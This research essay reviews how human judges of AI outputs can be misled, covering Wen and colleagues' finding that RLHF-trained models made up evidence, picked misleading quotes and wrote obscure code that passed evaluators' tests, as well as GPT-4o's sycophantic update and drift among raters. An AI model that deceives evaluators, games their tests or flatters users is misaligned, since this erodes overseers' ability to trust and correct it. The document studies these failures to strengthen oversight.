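*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this strategy in data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. They may have talked longer when the question was harder, but the pattern doesn't suggest that cross-examining the chatbot made the pairs successful.

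They then ran two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants knew anything useful about these subjects. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with an AI model and answered again. They knew that the model was usually right, and its initial answer was right for three of the four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's initial answer.

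The 71% average combines participants' ability to correct the model's wrong answers with their ability to accept its right ones, and these are very different. When the model's initial answer was wrong, participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of 192 cases, a catch rate of 38%. They rejected about 18% of its right answers, which is the false-alarm rate. The table compares these rates with those for consultancy, where the catch rate is the share of wrong advice that judges rejected. The false-alarm rate for human advisers is based on the assumption that they were honest in half the sessions.

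| Adviser | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, stories (Michael and colleagues) | 60% | about 12% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4, stories (Michael and colleagues) | 87% | 26% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 37% | 16% | 0.7 |
| AI model, law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | 38% | 18% | 0.6 |

The judges who had genuine quotations to examine did much better than the others, though the tasks differ in too many ways to credit the quotations alone. The last catch rate also overstates the participants' skill, because in 20 of the 72 successes the model gave the right answer itself during the conversation. Participants succeeded by drawing out contradictions or piecing together information from its replies in only 40 cases, about a fifth of all those where its first answer was wrong.

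### How help can harden a first answer

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A judge may come to believe an AI's answer, and further help from the AI can then strengthen that belief. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, conversation multiplied the odds that participants gave to the model's initial answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right, and still roughly doubled them when it was wrong.

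The second experiment gave people far more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, for a total of about 16 hours per person. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

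A later group of freelancers could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer and did about as well as the earlier group, so low effort is not an obvious explanation. However, the researchers had also changed the instructions and had not assigned people to the two groups at random. The questions may have been hard to settle online, and a search can turn up the same misunderstanding that misled the AI. An experiment could measure the effect of seeing the AI's answer first by having half the participants do their research before they see it. Each person got the questions in a random order, so the data could also show whether the freelancers improved over the 48 questions, but the planned analyses compared the two groups, not early and late answers.

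In the COVID-19 experiment, 75% of judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it when the consultant argued for the truth, but only 19% did when the consultant defended their wrong answer. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without a consultant, so some of the judges who stayed wrong might have done so anyway. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time.

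Hearing both sides seems to give judges some protection against an AI's wrong answers. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. They moved less towards its initial answer than the other participants did, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%), partly because the model was wrong only a quarter of the time. The gain on wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. But it is consistent with the COVID-19 results, in which people with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

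## Models trained to win their judges' approval

Judges can start to miss more mistakes even if their judgment stays the same. In RLHF, a developer trains a model to produce outputs that people approve, and people approve some wrong outputs more readily than others. If training makes the errors people approve more readily more common, the same judge will miss more of the model's mistakes.

Each column below describes 1,000 answers. In every column, a hypothetical judge approves 80% of right answers, 40% of obviously wrong ones and 80% of wrong but persuasive ones.

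| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 500 | 500 |
| Plainly wrong answers | 450 | 100 |
| Persuasively wrong answers | 50 | 400 |
| Approvals | 620 | 760 |
| Catch rate | 56% | 28% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.99 | 0.26 |

The catch rate halves, although the judge treats each kind of answer the same way it did before. A company that tracked only approvals would see a 14-point improvement, even though the model is right no more often. If the company tested the judge on the new answers, it might conclude that the judge had grown tired or careless. It could avoid this mistake by including some of the old answers as anchor items, because the judge would do as well on them as before.

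### An experiment with a before and an after

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. The study used two language models that were small for the time, with about seven billion parameters each. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could score both the models and the people judging them.

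They trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a reward model trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected on the same kind of question for their work on debate. The other used a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. For programs, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests.

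Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Beforehand, everyone practised on ten examples, and the researchers dropped applicants who did badly or simply agreed with the model. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and never saw the same question twice.

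Approval rose in all three cases, while the models' correctness barely improved.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Evaluators' catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

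Wen and colleagues report a "false positive rate", the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. In the first row it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, so the catch rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. They calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair. They also counted "unsure" as a rejection, so the catch rate includes some wrong answers that evaluators were only undecided about.

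The evaluators might simply have become readier to approve everything, but the published figures suggest otherwise. If a share c of the outputs is right and evaluators have a false-alarm rate f, then

approval rate − error rate = c(1 − 2f)

because approvals of wrong outputs appear in both rates and cancel out. For programs, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, so with c unchanged the false-alarm rate can't have moved much. For questions, where c was about one half, it fell by about two points with the Chatbot Arena reward and rose by about ten with the other. More leniency would have lowered the false-alarm rate substantially in every case. The evaluators had instead lost sensitivity, as in the hypothetical example.

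Evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, but not through lack of effort. They used the full three minutes per question to judge answers from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540). The error rate rose for most evaluators, including 71% and 76% in the two question settings and 90% in programming, though the programming result, based on ten people, was only just significant (p = 0.049).

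A further test suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

### What the models learned to do

Before RLHF, the question-answering model often argued badly for wrong answers. It might start by arguing for one choice and end by supporting the other, or make up irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent. It still made up evidence, but more convincingly, and one evaluator cited the model's made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing. It also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up. Its reasoning errors were more often subtle confusions of cause and effect.

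The programming model learned to pass the kind of test that evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of those in the answer key. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the tests in the answer key but failed the evaluator's first test, so the evaluator rejected it.

The trained model's wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests, which the model was good at passing. Many of them first looked for familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, which the model now made less often.

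A model can learn these tactics without intending to deceive. Training favours obscure mistakes because a program with one may still earn the full reward, whereas a program with an obvious mistake earns none. Automatic detection may not help much. Wen and colleagues tried a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified another model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

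### Objections and a failed replication

The time limit made the reading task very hard. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so evaluators would have had to read over 1,200 words a minute to finish one in three minutes. They could only search for relevant sentences. With an hour, they might have caught most of the invented evidence. But the annotators in *JudgmentBench* took a median of under two minutes to choose between two outputs, so such haste is realistic for some feedback used in training.

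The programming result depends on using the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human ratings. Passing those tests had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation between evaluators (0.63) and higher than that between actual correctness and the verdicts (0.49). The tests are therefore a reasonable approximation of how these ten people judged, but the result doesn't show what would happen with a reward model trained on ratings from programmers who test code more thoroughly.

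A more serious objection is that the model was trained on incomplete stories. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the model had seen only the first few hundred tokens of each story, and the reward model had seen none of it. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The trained model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, about 98% of the model's answers were the same letter.

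They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the whole story and using a newer model that reasoned before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the gain came from letting the models read the whole story.

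Wen and colleagues replied that the limits on the reward model were deliberate, because people with little time can't check a long passage either. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should see so little of the story. A company would normally let its model read the document it has to answer questions about. The programming setup had a milder form of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

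Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the study's three settings and did not repeat the human part, so they cannot rule out that their model became more persuasive when wrong as well as more accurate. Even if it did, rough figures for 1,000 answers show how much the greater accuracy would matter.

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF, original training | After RLHF, whole story, if the catch rate fell as much |
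|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 480 | 500 | 280 |
| Catch rate | 53% | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong answers approved | about 224 | about 351 | about 197 |

In the last column, evaluators are much worse at spotting a wrong answer than before the model was trained, but fewer wrong answers get past them. The original experiment is good evidence of what happens when a model is rewarded for approval and can't earn it by being right. A capable model could be in the same position on a problem beyond its abilities. But the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF, on questions a model can answer, lets more wrong answers past evaluators overall.

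*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language can rise together. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These measurements of the text don't show how often a careful reader would have been misled.

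### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The release finished on 25 April, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how ratings contributed. (Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear.)

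The ChatGPT update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change, so it is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives formal conditions under which a bias in preference data changes a model's behaviour, so the argument for the general mechanism doesn't depend on this one case.

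Ratings misled OpenAI a second time when it decided whether to release the update. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, and most of the standard evaluations looked good. None of the evaluations required before release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

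The testers noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings, but this doesn't establish that experience had made them better judges than ordinary users. They had not identified it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. Without that false-alarm rate, one correct warning is weak evidence that they could tell harmful updates from harmless ones.

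The testers also had a different task. A user who presses thumbs-up judges one answer, and one encouraging answer may be just what that user needed. The fault is that the model encourages everyone about everything, which a person can see only by comparing many conversations. More practice at rating single answers might not have helped users notice it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

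### Length, formatting and tone in public votes

Flattery is one of several features that win votes. Chatbot Arena's operators tried to measure some of the others in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength β and uses the difference between two strengths to predict which will win. LMSYS added a term for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

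Here z is the length of A's answer minus the length of B's, divided by their combined length and expressed in standard deviations. The coefficient γ measures the effect of length, and σ converts the total from log-odds into a probability. With γ at 0.249, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer should win about 56% of its contests with an equally strong model. Length had a far larger effect than lists, headings and bold text, whose coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031.

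After this correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from joint 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from joint 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS noted that its analysis was observational. Longer answers may win because they are more complete, in which case the correction removes some of the credit for real quality along with the bias.

Experiments that control the answers, as *JudgmentBench* did with length, give better evidence of a bias. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) compared answers with deliberate flaws and found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Having judges score accuracy separately from other qualities improved evaluations by language models but not by crowd workers.

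Style still influenced users' votes in later arenas. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a model won 20% of comparisons when its answer was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other model's and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of deeper thought, which would make slowness a surface cue too.

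*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. With other style features held constant, a one-standard-deviation difference raised the odds of winning by 11.0% for bold text, 8.3% for length and 16.8% for a more varied vocabulary. Correcting for all the style features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but the corrected ranking did not demonstrably match independent tests of ability any better than the original did. Style may therefore carry some information about quality, or the correction may remove about as much information as bias.

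The French figures can't show whether voters' preference for longer answers has weakened since 2024, because the two arenas measured style differences differently and had different voters and models. Bold text affected votes much less in longer conversations than when people voted after a single question. Formatting might lose its appeal as people read on, but users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have been more careful from the start.

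Developers can exploit stable preferences like these. Arena, the organisation that now runs Chatbot Arena, later added emojis and tone to its correction. It found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and that an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking once Arena corrected for tone. The site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The reward models used in RLHF can learn similar preferences from their data. According to *From Lists to Emojis*, current preference models favour longer responses even when they are no better, and adding less than 1% biased data is enough to introduce a significant bias towards a format.

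### Voters who became harder to please

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that people grew less impressed by the same models over time, as we would expect if the appeal of polished answers wore off with use. They analysed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models that their developers had left unchanged. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad.

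For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base averaging 17.1%. In the 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise was just as clear when Chen and colleagues followed the same voter over time (1.90 points a month), so it did not come only from harsher voters joining the site.

People who joined the site later were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points per month, so voting on the site was not the only cause. They had presumably used better models elsewhere or heard what AI could now do. Seeing an unusually strong model in the previous comparison made no measurable difference, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience of AI in general.

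The voters had become more willing to object, the opposite of what happens to people who search for rare targets. It is less clear whether their ability to tell good answers from bad changed. During 2024, the stronger model of each pair won a constant share of the votes that picked a winner. That share should have changed if voters had become much better or worse at telling the two models apart. But the records don't show which answers were correct. If the stronger models also wrote longer answers, voters who consistently favored length would have produced the same constant share.

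Another weakness of the study is that it identifies voters by network address, so two people in one household or office could count as one voter. The records also contain no text, only labels for each question's difficulty and type. Chen and colleagues found the same rise among easy questions and in each of the seven most common languages, but people may still have begun to ask questions that were harder in ways the labels miss.

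Rising standards don't necessarily lead to more rejections, since the models improve too. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was almost the same in those two months (20.6% and 19.4%), so the voters' standards had roughly kept pace with the models.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

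People can become more demanding in general and still like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views or no chatbot. All three chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, many involving a doubtful decision, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

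Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. They generally preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. The effect was small (0.19 standard deviations), but it appeared early and persisted for all three weeks.

Participants felt more understood by the chatbot over time, while the other reactions measured after each conversation, such as how good they felt, stayed level or declined slightly. The feeling of being understood started higher with the flattering chatbot and rose faster. Participants continued to find that chatbot more helpful than the others and were more inclined to act on its advice. They became less satisfied with their real conversations than participants with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of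 seven).

In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without being told how they differed, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. Some users may therefore recognise better advice and still prefer a more agreeable conversation, in which case a thumbs-up would record only their preference.

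Warmth seems to lose its appeal faster than agreement. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes month-long trials in which some people talked to an AI that tried to build a relationship with them. In the first conversation, they found it 11 percentage points more engaging than an AI that avoided doing so, but its appeal declined with repeated use.

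The results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. An AI can become less exciting while people get used to asking it for advice. The chatbots' manner also differed between the studies, since an AI can be friendly and still disagree. Neither result shows whether people became better at recognising flattery. Participants in the three-week experiment talked to only one chatbot, so they couldn't compare it with the others, and those who compared all three did so after only a few messages. Having people use all three chatbots for three weeks and then choose again would show whether experience changes their choice.

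### The missing evidence on experienced raters

None of this research measures whether people who have rated thousands of answers are harder to mislead. Wen and colleagues compared the same evaluators' accuracy on two versions of a model, not their accuracy at the beginning and end of the work. About 60% of Scale AI's users made three or fewer comparisons, and people who made fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3% of all comparisons. The French analysis treats every vote as independent, so it can't track individual voters over time. In a single-session study of 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that how often participants used AI made no detectable difference to how supportive they found a flattering chatbot, but this measured how much they used AI, not how much they had practised judging it.

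Researchers could learn more from the existing Chatbot Arena records, which include the length of each answer and an identifier for each voter. They could let the pull of length depend on n, the number of votes a person has already cast:

γ = γ₀ + γ₁ log(1 + n)

A negative γ₁ would mean that length affects votes less as voters gain practice. The analysis would have to compare each voter's early and late votes, because people who vote hundreds of times may have cared less about length from the start. It would also have to account for changes in the models, since extra length may be padding in one year's answers and useful detail in the next year's. Even then, a falling γ would show only that voters relied less on length, and they might have started to rely on tone instead.

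An experiment with known answers would be more informative. Researchers could have evaluators judge a few hundred outputs from a model trained as in Wen and colleagues' study, except that the model could read the whole story. After each verdict, a randomly chosen half of the evaluators would learn whether they were right and what they had missed. Programmers might learn to test large and unusual inputs, and readers might learn to check every quotation in its original context. All the evaluators would then judge new outputs from the same model and from one trained with a different reward. If the group with feedback outperformed the other group only on the first model's outputs, its members would have learned that model's tricks rather than a more general way of checking.

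## How changes in the judges reach the trained model

When the people who label training data change their habits, the effects can reach everyone who uses the finished model, whereas a programmer who approves commands without reading them mostly endangers their own files.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion website. Labellers chose the better of two summaries of a post, and after each round of RLHF the researchers sent some of the new model's summaries out for labelling. They trained each reward model on all the labels collected so far, so choices from the first batch still influenced the last model.

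### From a choice to a score

The reward model gives each output a score, r, and turns scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula that LMSYS used to rank chatbots:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A score difference of zero means judges choose A 50% of the time, 0.41 means 60%, and 0.85 means 70%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. If many judges compare the same two outputs, the best-fitting difference is the log-odds of the share who chose A, so a change in that share changes the scores.

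Suppose judges prefer a warm answer to a plain one 60% of the time in one batch and 70% of the time in a later one. If a reward model is trained on equal amounts of both, the combined rate is 65% and the model learns to score the warm answer 0.62 higher. If it is trained on the later batch alone, the gap is 0.85. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports training the reward model on all the preference data available in each round, but using only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. Older labels would therefore dilute the effect of a recent drift in the judges' preferences on the reward model, but not on the DPO stage.

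Training the model can then magnify the change. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, and the strength of that penalty, λ, limits how strongly training favours high-scoring responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show that if drift raises the score difference between two responses by Δr, the ideal trained model's odds of producing the favoured one are multiplied by e^(Δr/λ). A shift in judges' preference from 50% to 53% gives a Δr of 0.12. With the penalty of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, the odds would rise about elevenfold. Real training stops well short of this ideal, and it magnifies the judges' sound preferences in the same way, but a shift too small to notice in the labels could still become obvious in the model's output.

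If the trained model always answers warmly, both outputs in each pair of the next batch are warm, so warmth no longer affects the difference between their scores. The judges may still like warmth too much, but their new choices can't show whether they do. To find out, researchers would need to have them judge some of the old warm and plain answers again.

### Why a drift in taste looks like a better model

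Developers can measure changes in the judges with anchor items, which are the same pairs of outputs placed in more than one batch. Suppose judges prefer the first output of each pair 60% of the time in an earlier batch and 70% in a later one. Because the outputs are the same, the judges must have changed. In log-odds, the shift is 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44.

In the later batch, a new model beats the old one 65% of the time, a log-odds of 0.62. If the drift affected this comparison as much as the anchors, the judges' earlier standard would have given

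0.62 − 0.44 = 0.18, or about 54%

The new model's win rate was 65%, and roughly 70% of its lead over an even 50% came from the change in the judges. Without the anchors, the developer could not have separated the judges' effect from the model's.

The correction works only if the drift affects both comparisons equally. Suppose judges have developed a taste for longer answers. If the new model's answers are no longer than the old model's, the drift hasn't helped it, and 65% is right. If they are longer by twice the difference in the anchor pairs, the drift has added 0.88, and by the earlier standard the new model would win only 43% of the time. The same anchor result could therefore occur with a clear improvement or a decline. To find out which taste has changed, a developer needs several sets of anchor pairs, each varying a single feature such as length or tone.

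The questions have to stay the same too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a change in the mix of questions on Chatbot Arena while some models were being retired, and the resulting Bradley–Terry ranking was completely different. An anchor made of two fixed models could also shift if they answered new questions each month.

### Harsher judges and pooled labels

If judges simply become harder to please, choices between two outputs need not change. When a judge marks both outputs down by the same amount h, the difference is

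(r_A − h) − (r_B − h) = r_A − r_B

The Chatbot Arena votes broadly fit this. "Both are bad" votes rose month after month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed level during 2024.

Labels that mark a single output as good or bad lack this protection. Chen and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's models improved greatly between May 2023 and August 2024, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end as at the start. A reward model trained only on those rejections, pooled across the period, would have learned almost no difference between the older and newer models, because the voters' rising standard had cancelled out the improvement.

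Chen and colleagues found a significant rise in "both are bad" verdicts for 17 of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes, so anyone tracking the models one at a time would have concluded that nearly all had got worse. They also tested a correction. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this drift from the model's results. The average rise fell from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19, though three models kept a significant upward trend and one a downward trend.

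This is the best evidence that anchors work on real judgements of AI output. It also shows that most of the drift was common to all the models, as the correction requires. But removing drift isn't always desirable. If people now reject answers because they have learned what a good one looks like, the later standard may be the better target for training. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting results by both a fixed standard and the current one.

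### How many anchors are enough

Small checks miss large drifts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 60% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

anchor comparisons in each batch. With 300 per batch, a difference of nearly eight points could be chance.

Showing judges exactly the same pairs again takes fewer comparisons, because the difficulty of each pair stays constant. The number needed depends on how often people change their minds. In the study of "rather than" by Zamaraeva and colleagues, two annotators each saw 80 hidden repeats and kept their first label on 61 and 67 of them, so between them they changed 20% of their labels. At that rate, about 625 repeated pairs would be enough to detect the same five-point shift.

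Both figures depend on every verdict being independent. Judges who share an employer, instructions and a workload may shift together, in which case many more are needed.

How much the anchors add to the workload depends on the size of the project. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches with over a million comparisons in total, or more than 70,000 a batch on average. Adding 1,470 anchors to a batch of that size would increase the work by about 2%. If the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released had arrived in ten equal batches, the same number of anchors would have added 23% to each.

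### What developers have reported

Stiennon and colleagues worried about "labeler drift", so in most batches they included comparisons between summaries from their basic model, trained without human feedback, and summaries by the posts' authors. They reasoned that if labellers began to choose one source more or less often, the labellers' preferences were probably changing. The rate stayed "relatively constant, within noise".

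That result is reassuring about large shifts, but the researchers reported neither the rates nor the number of comparisons, so it's unclear how small a drift they could have detected. They also supervised their labellers unusually closely, through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls, so we can't assume the same stability in a project that hires thousands of people through contractors.

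No developer seems to have published a comparable check since. *Llama 2* does show that, from batch to batch, annotators increasingly rated two responses as almost equally good and less often rated one as significantly better. Meta attributes this to its improving models, which gave annotators harder choices. That is probably the main reason, but annotators who had become worse at telling responses apart would have produced the same pattern. Meta was also adding annotators and collecting longer conversations. If Meta had repeated a few hundred of the first week's pairs in the last week, it could have separated these explanations, provided the change was large.

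The more recent *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chatbots, with trained annotators' preferences as the main source of reward. Before the public launch, annotators compared several versions with GPT-4o. Version 3 won 37.4% of the time and version 7 won 46.2%. Using the same opponent makes these win rates easier to compare, but later versions would also have gained if annotators had merely grown tired of GPT-4o's style.

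Bradley–Terry scores add up, which allows a rough test for drift. Annotators preferred each version to the one before it between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. Adding four such steps to version 3's score gives version 7 a predicted win rate against GPT-4o of between 38% and 47%. The observed rate, 46.2%, is near the top of that range. This shows no sign of a large drift, but the range is too wide to rule out a moderate one, and the way the team counted ties could affect the result.

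The team also learned not to trust the reward model too much. The reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. When real users tried version 12, their depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning. The cause was overfitting, not a change in the annotators, but an outside measure could also expose annotator drift, though engagement is a poor one for a model meant to give accurate answers.

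The team routinely counts features such as length, emojis and stock phrases in the responses that annotators chose and in those they rejected. Any developer could easily do the same. If emojis became more common among the chosen responses from one batch to the next, while the pairs shown to annotators stayed similar, that would suggest the annotators' taste had changed. This method can only detect changes in features that developers have thought to count.

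### What inconsistent labels do to a reward model

Judges also contradict themselves at random, which does limited harm. If judges prefer A to B 80% of the time and a random 10% of their labels then flip, the recorded share falls to 74%, and the difference between the reward model's scores for A and B shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. The reward model still ranks A above B. More labels make that ranking more certain but don't restore the lost difference.

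Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many contradictions are not random. They looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once in two public collections of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator gave the same exchange, "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs.

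The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Developers training a model on this data would teach it different limits for nearly one request in five, depending on which version they used.

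The flips don't show that the remaining annotators were right. An annotator who scores every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so removing inconsistent annotators may favour those who call everything harmful. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes. The paper's abstract describes the 13.2 points as the shift that filtering causes, but the analysis reports it as the gap between the two halves. If the halves were equal in size and rated the same requests, dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

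Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The older evidence is discouraging. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help, and that including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them. Ghafouri and colleagues also could not use people's backgrounds, politics or psychology to predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't easily screen for inconsistency when hiring.

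### When judges shift together

A shared change is harder to average away. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that distressing or exhausting work might alter what raters reward, for example by making them favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in that state, and it raises their preference for such a response by δ, the overall preference becomes

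p = p₀ + fδ

If a fifth of the labels are affected and preferences in those labels shift by 15 points, the overall preference shifts by three points, no matter how many labels the developer buys.

This is still a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content, and nobody has shown that strain changed the choices of RLHF raters. Testing whether the preference for comfort grows with exposure would require companies' records of what each rater had seen. The argument about measurement is stronger than the one about distress because it applies to any shift that raters share, including a growing preference for longer answers or a habit of approving quickly.

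Developers often test a reward model on labels held back from training. If the same raters supplied those labels in the same period as the training labels, the reward model will predict the raters' shifted choices well and pass the test. A more demanding test would compare its predictions with choices by people from another employer, or with anchor labels from an earlier month. Using AI judges doesn't avoid the problem, because a preference in the judging model can carry over into the model it helps to train.

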